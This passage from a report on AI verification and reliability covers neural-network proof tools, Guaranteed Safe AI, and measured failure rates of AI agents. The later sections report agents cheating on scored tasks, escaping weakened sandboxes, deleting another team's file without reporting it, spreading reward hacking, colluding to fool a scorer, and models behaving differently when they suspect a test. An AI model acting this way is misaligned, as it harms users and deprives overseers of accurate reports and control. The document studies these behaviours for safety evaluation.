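The lower bound on s is the lowest h₁ minus the highest h₂. For errors up to 0.25, that is 2.5 − 1.5 = 1, which proves that the car brakes. For errors up to 0.6, it is 1.8 − 2.2 = −0.4, so the proof fails even though the car would always brake. It fails because interval bounds ignore that both neurons have the same input x, and so combine the lowest h₁, which requires x to be 1.4, with the highest h₂, which requires x to be 2.6.

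Splitting the range of x in two fixes this. If x is between 1.4 and 2, h₁ is at least 1.8 and h₂ at most 1.6, so s is at least 0.2. If x is between 2 and 2.6, h₁ is at least 2.4 and h₂ at most 2.2, so s is again at least 0.2. Together, the two cases prove that the car brakes. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that such methods can make silly mistakes by overestimating ranges but work well in practice.

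### Exact solving

Engineers can also split the problem into cases by whether a neuron's input is negative. If x is at least y, then h₂ = x − y and s = 2y, which is at least 0.8. If x is less than y, then h₂ = 0 and s = x + y, which is at least 1.8. The network is a simple linear formula in each case, so finding its minimum is easy. But the number of cases can double with every ReLU neuron. A network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

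Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, avoided most of these cases. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear inequalities. Reluplex first looks for a solution that may break some of the ReLU rules, then repairs the violations one by one, and splits a neuron into two cases only if repeated repairs fail.

Katz and colleagues applied the Reluplex verification algorithm to 45 experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons, five inputs that describe the two aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. One of the ten properties they checked is that the network must not report that there is no conflict when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

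*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that checking one property originally took from seconds to days, and that some checks never finished. In the 2026 competition, the three best tools on these networks each settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination. Each tool proved that the property held in 139 combinations and found counterexamples in the other 47.

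The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, bounds each neuron with a sloping line instead of a constant. In the braking example with errors up to 0.6, x − y lies between −0.2 and 2.2. The straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU curve over this range never falls below the curve, so:

h₂ ≤ (11/12) × (x − y + 0.2)

Substituting this into s = h₁ − h₂ gives:

s ≥ (x + 23y − 2.2) / 12

The right-hand side is smallest at x = 1.4 and y = 0.4, where it equals 0.7. This bound is close to the true minimum of 0.8 and proves, without any splitting, that the car brakes. If such bounds are not enough, the tool splits a neuron into its two cases, bounds each again, and discards every case it has proved safe. This procedure is called branch and bound. Graphics processors can work on many of the cases at once.

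The table shows some of α,β-CROWN's results on the main set of problems.

| Networks | Parameters per network | Properties | Proved | Refuted by a counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
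| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| All 24 benchmarks | 100 to 138 million | 3,373 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 209 |

The tool solved 94% of the problems, but this rate doesn't generalize to all networks, because researchers proposed the problems and the competing teams voted on which to include. The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a problem is: the largest network posed no difficulty, while 77 properties of vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters went unsolved. Difficulty also depends on the size of the input region and on how many neurons can switch between their two cases within it.

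Some small networks will probably always be hard to verify. One benchmark encodes logic puzzles as networks, so that determining whether a network has the specified property solves the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and computer scientists generally believe that no algorithm can do that.

Developers can train networks in ways that make proofs easier, but this lowers the networks' accuracy. The competition included classifiers that researchers had trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One network classified 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly, and for 66.0% of the images its answer provably stayed correct under any change of up to 2 of 255 brightness steps. For a network trained for changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Conventionally trained networks classify more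 than 95% of these images correctly, but without such a guarantee.

#### Mistakes by the verifiers

Eight of the 13 competing tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed counterexample. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, did so 94 times. α,β-CROWN did so once, on a benchmark that its developers designed to catch unsound verifiers.

The organizers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no such check for a claimed proof, which they count as correct unless another tool refutes it. A tool called ACT received full marks for claiming to have proved all 200 vision-transformer properties, although no other tool proved more than 123. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its claims need confirmation. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean and Isabelle already check proofs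 about software and mathematics.

Many verifiers also model the network with exact arithmetic, while a real network rounds after each operation, so a property that barely holds in theory can fail on a particular machine.

AI can also help build these tools. A team at Stony Brook University used Anthropic's coding agent to create the verifier Vibecheck in two months, and it finished second, with 3,108 problems solved and no recorded errors.

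### Randomized smoothing

A different method uses only the network's outputs, not its internals, so it works for networks of any size that developers can practically run many times. It makes many copies of an image, adds normally distributed random noise with standard deviation σ to every brightness value in each copy, runs the network on the copies and returns the most common answer.

Suppose the most common class has probability at least p₁ and every other class has probability at most p₂. The vote then gives the same answer for every image within this distance of the original:

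R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in their brightness values. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

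The formula works because the noisy copies of two similar images overlap. If the image moves by a distance d, the probability of the winning class can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − d/σ). It falls that far when the boundary between the classes is flat and the image moves straight toward it. If p₂ is 1 − p₁, the winning class keeps its majority until d reaches σ × Φ⁻¹(p₁), which is the distance the formula gives.

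With σ = 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and p₁ = 0.99, the radius is 1.16. An attacker could change one brightness value from 0 to 1 and stay within this radius. But an attacker who spread the change evenly over an image with 150,000 brightness values would have to change each by less than one of its 255 steps.

The formula is a theorem, but the guarantee for a particular image is statistical because testers have to estimate p₁ from samples, and an unlucky sample can make it look too high. If all n noisy copies get the same answer, testers can claim with 99.9% confidence that p₁ is at least about 1 − 6.9/n, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule. With 100,000 copies, this gives a radius of 3.8σ. Doubling the radius at the same noise level would take roughly 500 trillion copies. Increasing the noise also enlarges the radius, but it hides more of the image and makes the classifier less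 accurate.

### Compact proofs of accuracy

Robustness proofs usually cover only inputs close to a given one. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead proved lower limits on a network's accuracy over all possible inputs. They trained 151 tiny transformers, the kind of network that language models use, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so the researchers could also test every one and compare the proven limits with the true accuracy, which averaged 99.92%.

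They first worked out how the networks solve the task. Each network has one attention head, which mixes information from the four input numbers and gives larger numbers more weight. The weight grows about 3.4-fold each time a number increases by one. For the input 5, 17, 20 and 9, the head gives 20 about 40 times as much weight as 17. The network then copies whichever number dominates the mix.

The researchers used parts of this explanation to write shorter proofs. For example, they showed that if a network is right on certain simpler inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on more complicated inputs made from the same numbers. In the table, a proof's length is the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute its guarantee.

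| Method of proof | Approximate operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of attention | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a technique for combining errors more tightly | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. Even shorter proofs lose much more, because they have to assume that everything the explanation leaves out does as much damage as possible, even if the real errors are small and mostly cancel.

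These worst cases multiply when parts of the network feed into one another. When the researchers approximated the components of the attention calculation separately, the limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. This would be a serious problem for language models, which have many layers. They suggest estimating typical errors instead of assuming the worst, but the result would no longer be a proof.

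Proofs of the same length gave better guarantees for networks that followed the simple explanation more closely. Compact proofs can therefore also be used to test explanations, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents them mainly as a way to do this, citing further work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) seeks provable guarantees for automatically discovered circuits, the parts of a network that perform a particular task. However, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues report in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) that verification of large language models still relies mainly on probing and testing.

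### Scale and specification

Scale is a difficult obstacle, but researchers have made steady progress. Problems that once took days now take less than two minutes, and tools have proved properties of a network with 138 million parameters. A language model with 100 billion parameters is about 700 times as large. Better bounds and faster computers may reduce that gap, and randomized smoothing avoids it by providing only a statistical guarantee.

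The lack of a specification is a separate problem, and faster tools don't solve it. Local robustness is easy to write down:

for every image x′ within distance r of x, class(x′) = class(x)

This formula doesn't require the classification to be correct, so a network that labels every image a cat satisfies it. The formula is useful for images because people can label the original and agree that tiny changes in brightness shouldn't change the label. With text, however, a small change often should change the output. "Can I take this drug with alcohol?" and "Can I take this drug without alcohol?" differ by a few letters but need different answers.

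Researchers adapted robustness to language for the competition's sentence classifiers. Some sentences ask whether a chatbot is human, and others are medical questions. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which a much smaller network then classifies. The researchers generated rewordings of each sentence, drew the smallest box around the resulting lists, and used the tools to try to prove that the small network puts every point in the box in the right class.

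α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases, but only 418 of the properties were true. Even these proofs cover only the small network. They assume that the language model has turned the sentence into suitable numbers, and another rewording with the same meaning could fall outside the box.

"The model does no harm" has no agreed formal statement. The same explanation of how locks work can help a locksmith or a burglar, so a definition of harm has to refer to what people do with the model's text and what happens as a result, as well as to the text itself.

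### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose including those consequences in the proof. Their approach has three parts:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- **Safety specification:** a statement of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a method that produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model, such as an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

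Suppose an AI system controls the drain of a 100-liter tank. The world model allows between 0 and 3 liters to flow in each minute. The specification is that the tank never overflows. The system checks the level once a minute, and if the tank holds at least 90 liters, it opens the drain for the next minute, which removes 5 liters. The level can rise from just under 90 liters to just under 93 before the drain opens, and then falls by at least 2 liters during the minute the drain is open. So the tank never overflows if it starts below 90 liters. If the controller is a neural network, the verifier also has to prove that it opens the drain at every level from 90 liters up, a kind of property that α,β-CROWN can check.

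If a storm brings in 6 liters a minute, the tank will overflow even though the proof is valid. Dalrymple and colleagues don't require a complete model of the world, but they want it to cover every effect relevant to the specification and to be cautious where feasible. But if the engineers assume an inflow of 6 liters a minute, no controller can pass with this drain, even one that would work in any likely weather.

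#### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics, including Zac Hatfield-Dodds, object that nobody can model the world well enough to prove safety against the dangers that matter most. Engineers verified parts of the software that landed NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely. Proving that an arbitrary DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on the human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need accurate data about starting conditions, and a map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

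Critics see the same difficulty with information. A genuine photograph can mislead people if someone presents it in the wrong context, so a proof that a chatbot never misinforms anyone would need a model of its readers. Someone using a chatbot over the internet also can't easily confirm that it is the system the proof describes.

Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, replies that engineers can design systems to be provable instead of trying to prove things about existing ones. seL4's designers did this when they kept interrupts mostly disabled. *Spec2Weights* (2026) takes a similar approach to neural networks. A language model writes a network from a specification, and researchers then certify the result.

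Supporters also point out that many of their goals are narrower than the critics suggest. They propose DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens and AI chips that provably stop working outside a permitted area. Proving that a synthesizer rejects every order matching a list of dangerous sequences requires a specification about strings of the letters A, C, G and T, but no simulation of a human body. This narrower specification makes the proof possible, but the proof would not cover a pathogen missing from the list or a customer who buys harmless-looking fragments from several suppliers and joins them.

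Small versions of the proposal already work. One benchmark in the 2026 competition combines a controller, a model of the system it controls and a neural certificate, which is a network that marks which states are safe. The tools have to prove or refute that, within given limits, every state marked as safe satisfies the safety rules and the system never moves from a marked state to an unmarked one. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 cases, proving six and refuting six. These systems have two to six variables, such as position and speed, and people can write down the equations that govern them. The results support Omohundro's argument for control systems of this kind, but they don't address the critics' concerns about viruses and misinformation, for which no one has comparable equations.

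### How ARIA changed course

The best-funded test of these ideas that this report covers is Safeguarded AI, a program run by the British government research funder ARIA (Advanced Research and Invention Agency). The program's original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", systems that verify the AI's actions before allowing them.

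The program's revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), gives two reasons for changing this plan. AI progress had been faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training specialized AI models to building tools for formal modeling and proof. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the program now concentrates on making society more resilient. Its first applications are in cybersecurity, and it hopes to reach other areas later, including energy, transport and medical devices.

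ARIA still funds mathematical languages for describing physical systems, uncertainty and neural networks, and wants specifications that limit the probability of harm, so it has not conceded that the critics are right about world models. But it is starting with software, where engineers already have precise specifications and AI models can write most of the proofs. It has also stopped relying on the gatekeeper agreement that would have turned its technical results into a general safeguard for powerful AI. The program runs until the end of 2027, so there is little evidence yet about how far its methods will extend beyond software.

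### NIST's impossibility proof

In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters that stop an AI system from producing forbidden content. If the proof established this, it would rule out an important kind of guarantee, no matter how good the tools became.

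The proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits", where x is a prompt that the policy blocks.

1. There are infinitely many blocked prompts but only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer. Each program outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true for infinitely many values of x.
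2. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of the statement for some x. A program could then search through all possible proofs, find one that the checker accepts, and output that x.
3. The search program has a fixed part and the number n. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, or 20 bits for a million. For large n, the whole program is therefore much shorter than n bits.
4. A program shorter than n bits would then output x, which contradicts the statement. For large n, the checker therefore can't prove any such statement, although infinitely many are true.

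This reasoning works if the checker accepts only true statements, but the result is about how far a prompt can be compressed. A filter doesn't need to compute the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, and that length doesn't show whether the prompt asks for instructions to build a bomb. By Vassilev's definition, the policy also already blocks the prompts in the theorem.

A simple counterexample shows that the conclusion about guardrails doesn't follow. Suppose a system answers 100 approved questions and blocks everything else. It blocks infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies and some true statements about those prompts have no proof, yet no adversarial prompt gets through. The system would not be very useful, but the proof doesn't require it to be. A proof of NIST's broader claim would need to show that any filter that lets through enough legitimate requests must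 also let through some harmful ones.

Vassilev gives a second version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. It has the same problem. To prove the theorem, Vassilev has to show that there is a true statement the checker can't prove. But in one of the proof's two cases, the statement about program length is false, and Vassilev counts the checker's failure to prove it as enough.

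NIST's practical advice is still sensible. It recommends that developers search constantly for new attacks, update their guardrails, and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. Results from actual attacks support this advice better than the theorem does. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which most individual attacks failed, but attackers could get nearly every AI agent to break its rules within 100 attempts. These results are strong evidence about those agents' guardrails, but they don't show that every possible guardrail must fail.

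"Superintelligence cannot be contained" used the theory of computation to argue that nobody could contain a superintelligent AI, because no method can predict what every program will do. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that the programs people care about are not arbitrary. The seL4 team's work in software verification supports this reply. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will finish, but the team proved that every system call in its kernel finishes.

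## Measured failure rates of language models and driverless cars

Developers can measure how often a system fails even if nobody can write a specification for its job. The best data of this kind come from driverless cars, which have driven well over a hundred million miles on public roads. The data on language-model agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a command line or a web browser, come mostly from tests.

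### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates agents by their time horizon, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs an agent six times on each task, and fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the time people needed. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

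Failing half the time is far from any integrity level, since even level 1 tolerates at most one dangerous failure in ten demands. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which still means one failure in five and is much shorter. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's figures for GPT-5, a model from August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. METR's curve has this form:

odds of success = (50% horizon ÷ task length)ᵏ

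GPT-5's two figures make k about 0.8. The last three rows of the table extend the same curve to higher success rates.

| Success rate | Failures | Task length for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 1 in 5 | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 29 seconds |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 2 seconds |

Those three rows are only rough estimates. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The curve may also have the wrong shape. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. If so, GPT-5 might still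 fail on about one in five of the 9-minute tasks.

The horizon also doesn't distinguish between tasks a model always fails and tasks it fails only sometimes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So its 50% success rate partly reflects which tasks it can do. If a company uses an agent for one kind of task, the agent may be far more or far less reliable than the horizon suggests, and the company can find out which by testing it on that task.

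METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score most of them, while real work is messier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how agents perform in the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in the software that runs trained models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

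*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that at 80% success, horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The size of this gap is uncertain because Naam derived the benchmark horizons from a general index of model capability, and because some of the tasks that researchers delegate may be impossible for anyone, an objection he discusses himself. But his estimate is consistent with METR's own finding that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

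Most of these failures only waste time. Integrity levels limit dangerous failures, so a fairer comparison needs a count of the times agents do something they shouldn't.

### Cheating and sandbox tests

The security company Gray Swan has included such a count in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* since early December 2026. It gave 20 models the same 25 scenarios and recorded how often each one cheated. A model cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which the user asks for more free space in a shared store of build files. One model deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

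OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, the highest. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The large differences between models are therefore real, but the order of the best few is uncertain. An average of 0.8% could come from a model that cheats one time in five in a single scenario and never in the other 24. When testers generalize to scenarios they haven't written, each scenario counts as one independent test, however often they repeat it. By the 3/n rule, a model that never cheated in 25 scenarios could still cheat in up to 12% of similar ones.

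Anthropic tests whether its models stay inside a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from the rest of the machine. It deliberately weakened the sandbox and counted the scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the older Mythos 5 in 39%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

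Anthropic also reports a rate from monitored use of an intermediate model, Mythos 5.1. A group of unwanted actions that the model took to complete users' tasks occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, where a completion is one response from the model.

The table sets these rates beside the integrity levels for functions that act on demand.

| Measurement | Rate | Level whose limits contain this number |
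|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheating | 5 in 8 | None |
| Claude Mythos 5, leaving the sandbox | 2 in 5 | None |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, leaving the sandbox | 1 in 32 | 1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, cheating | 1 in 125 | 2 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, unwanted actions in monitored use | Under 1 in 10,000 | 4 |

Closely related models from one company appear at level 1 by one measurement and level 4 by another. The two rates count different actions, but most of the difference probably comes from the denominators. Testers choose scenarios that give a model both an opportunity and an incentive to misbehave, while most ordinary requests give it little incentive.

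#### From a hard scenario to an ordinary task

Gray Swan describes its tasks as ordinary, and their subjects are. But an agent can cheat only where a shortcut exists, so the rate per task in real use depends on two quantities:

rate per task = share of tasks that offer a shortcut × rate of cheating when one exists

If one task in 200 offers a shortcut like those in the scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat on about one task in 25,000 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on about one in 320. If one task in ten offers a shortcut, both rates would be 20 times higher. Scenario tests estimate only how often a model cheats when a shortcut is available. To estimate how often real tasks offer one, a developer has to sample real tasks and count those that do.

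The second quantity isn't constant either. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, involving 20,111 agents, that varied what each agent could see of its teammates' work.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No earlier work, but a notice that work passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected | 34% |
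| A teammate's cheat that had been accepted | 94% |
| In networks of 256 agents, no neighbor that cheated | 2% |
| In the same networks, a neighbor that cheated | 44% |

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more often on a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the time compared with 32%. A test of single agents could therefore miss most of the cheating in a team. Failures that spread this way violate the 3/n rule's assumption of independence, so 1,000 agents working together might provide little more evidence than one. Faisal describes an extreme case from July 2026, in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool a benchmark's scorer.

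#### Counting the failures

A measured rate also depends on who decides what counts as cheating and how many cases they catch. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute used a language model to monitor agents' reasoning and actions. The institute compared the monitor's results with cases people had identified, and treats those results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on a judge by planting shortcuts in a well-known set of programming tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. This gives a reliable count for the planted shortcuts, but not for others an agent might invent.

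Collections of real incidents show what kinds of failure occur, but not how often. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, of which a language model rated 121 as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without incident, so the list can't give a failure rate. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is smaller and more detailed. It includes 25 cases with both overreach and deception, but none in which an agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased its logs. AI companies that bill by use could turn such reports into failure rates, as IBM did.

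### When the model suspects a test

A flight computer can't distinguish a test from a flight if its inputs are the same, but a language model may detect signs of a test, such as a fictional company or a password left in a suspiciously convenient place, and then behave better than it otherwise would. A British government institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

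Suppose a model passes 1,000 independent tests but identifies 960 of them as possible tests. If this doesn't affect its behavior, the results support a failure rate below 0.3%. An assessor who won't assume that can count only the other 40 tests, which support a rate below 7.5%. More tests of the same kind would lower that limit slowly, because only 1 in 25 would count.

Suspicion could in principle explain all of the improvement in the sandbox tests. If a model suspected a test in 92% of scenarios and never left the sandbox in those, but still left it in 39% of the scenarios it took for real, its measured rate would be 3.1%. There is no evidence that this happened. Opus 5.5 voiced suspicion less often than Mythos 5.2 but left the sandbox at almost the same rate, which suggests much of the improvement is real. But Anthropic acknowledges that suspicion makes the model's behavior in real use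 harder to predict.

A model can also suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. It may have the same suspicion during real work, in which case testing and use differ less than one would infer from the 96% figure. Developers can make tests more realistic or draw them from records of real tasks, and compare the results with monitored use.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

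Some failures matter even if they happen once in a hundred million requests, and testers may never see one. Before choosing each word, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next word. Ordinary testing discards these probabilities, but since 2024 researchers have tried to use them to estimate the rates of rare failures. Multiplying the probabilities of the words in a particular harmful answer gives the probability that the model will produce it, even if it would need billions of attempts to do so.

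#### Extrapolating from the worst queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues compute the probability that each test query draws out the unwanted behavior. Nearly all these probabilities are tiny. The researchers use the largest ones to forecast the highest probability among many more queries. They do this with extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use for floods.

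They first convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). At the upper end of this scale, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. Each tenfold increase in queries therefore multiplies the exponent of the worst probability by a constant factor below 1. In the hypothetical example below, the first two rows are measurements, which give a factor of 0.7.

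| Queries | Chance that the worst query produces the behavior | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻¹⁰ | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁴·⁹, or one in 80,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻³·⁴, or one in 2,700 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 10⁻²·⁴, or one in 250 | Forecast |

A tester who only ran these 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no failures. According to the forecast, a million users' queries will probably include one that fails about once in 250 attempts. Someone who repeats that query could easily trigger the failure.

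The researchers tested such forecasts on query volumes up to about a thousand times larger than the sample. They could predict how often high-risk queries would appear even when the test set contained none. An alternative method, which assumed a log-normal distribution, moderately underestimated the most extreme probabilities, and this led to very large errors in predicting how often dangerous queries would occur.

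#### Estimating the probability from inside the model

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two approaches to a related problem, estimating how often a model will choose a particular word as its most likely output when inputs are drawn from a known distribution.

Importance sampling draws inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrects the estimate to match real use. Suppose a model fails only when two unusual words both appear, each with an independent chance of one in 10,000. The failure rate is then one in 100 million. Testers instead draw inputs in which each word appears half the time, so a quarter of the tests fail. Each word is 5,000 times as common as in real use, so each failure is given a weight of 1/5,000². Multiplying that weight by a quarter gives one in 100 million, the correct rate, and a few hundred tests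 are enough to estimate it. Testers need a way to find which inputs to favor. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients, which show how a small change in the input would affect the output.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, fits a simple distribution to numbers inside the model and calculates how often they would reach values that cause the rare output. For example, if the rare word's score averages five standard deviations below the level at which the model would output it, then under a normal distribution it would reach that level about once in 3.5 million inputs. Testers don't have to find a failing input, so the approach could in principle work for failures that nobody knows how to trigger.

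Wu and Hilton tested importance sampling and activation extrapolation on transformers with one, two and four layers. They ran about four billion samples to establish the true probabilities, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs of the model. Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both did better than ordinary sampling. The experiment covered single words and fairly simple distributions of inputs in very small models, a task much simpler than estimating how often an agent will do something catastrophic over a day's work.

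Later research has used the same idea in training. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Stephen Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a sampler to seek out bad outputs and then trained the main model to make those outputs less likely. Their method balanced average quality against the probability of bad outputs better than standard training did.

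#### How this differs from a reliability growth model

Forecasts from the worst queries, like the growth models that Butler and Finelli tried, extend a straight line past the data. But the forecasts concern one fixed language model, not a program that changes with every repair, and they extend the line by about three orders of magnitude instead of eleven. Researchers can also check the forecasts by running the larger number of queries.

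Like the old methods, the newer ones assume that unseen failures have the same kind of cause as the near misses in the data. No such forecast would have predicted the fault in OpenBSD, because ordinary traffic came no closer to triggering it from one year to the next. A language model could have a similar failure that depends on one exact phrase, and importance sampling would also miss it if nothing in the gradients pointed toward that phrase. Forecasts from the worst queries also depend on the operational profile, as ordinary testing does. They can show that a common kind of risk will become unacceptably large, but a low forecast is weaker evidence that a model is safe.

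### How many miles a safety claim needs

Driverless cars raise the same statistical problem, but with better data. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to drive to show that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Americans then died in traffic at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, the fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to support the claim at 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

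| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without any such outcome to support the human rate | Miles to estimate the rate within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

The numbers in the last column are larger because an estimate within 20% requires about 96 events. Showing that a fleet's death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers would take around 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove this through test driving before selling the cars, and that regulators would need other evidence and rules that adapt as experience grows.

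The death rate for human drivers is a modest target by the standards of safety engineering. At an average of 30 miles per hour, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one per three million hours, which falls in the range for integrity level 2. Level 4 requires a rate at least 30 times lower. People accept this risk from human drivers, and comparing driverless cars with them takes far fewer miles than demonstrating ultra-high reliability.

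### Waymo's record

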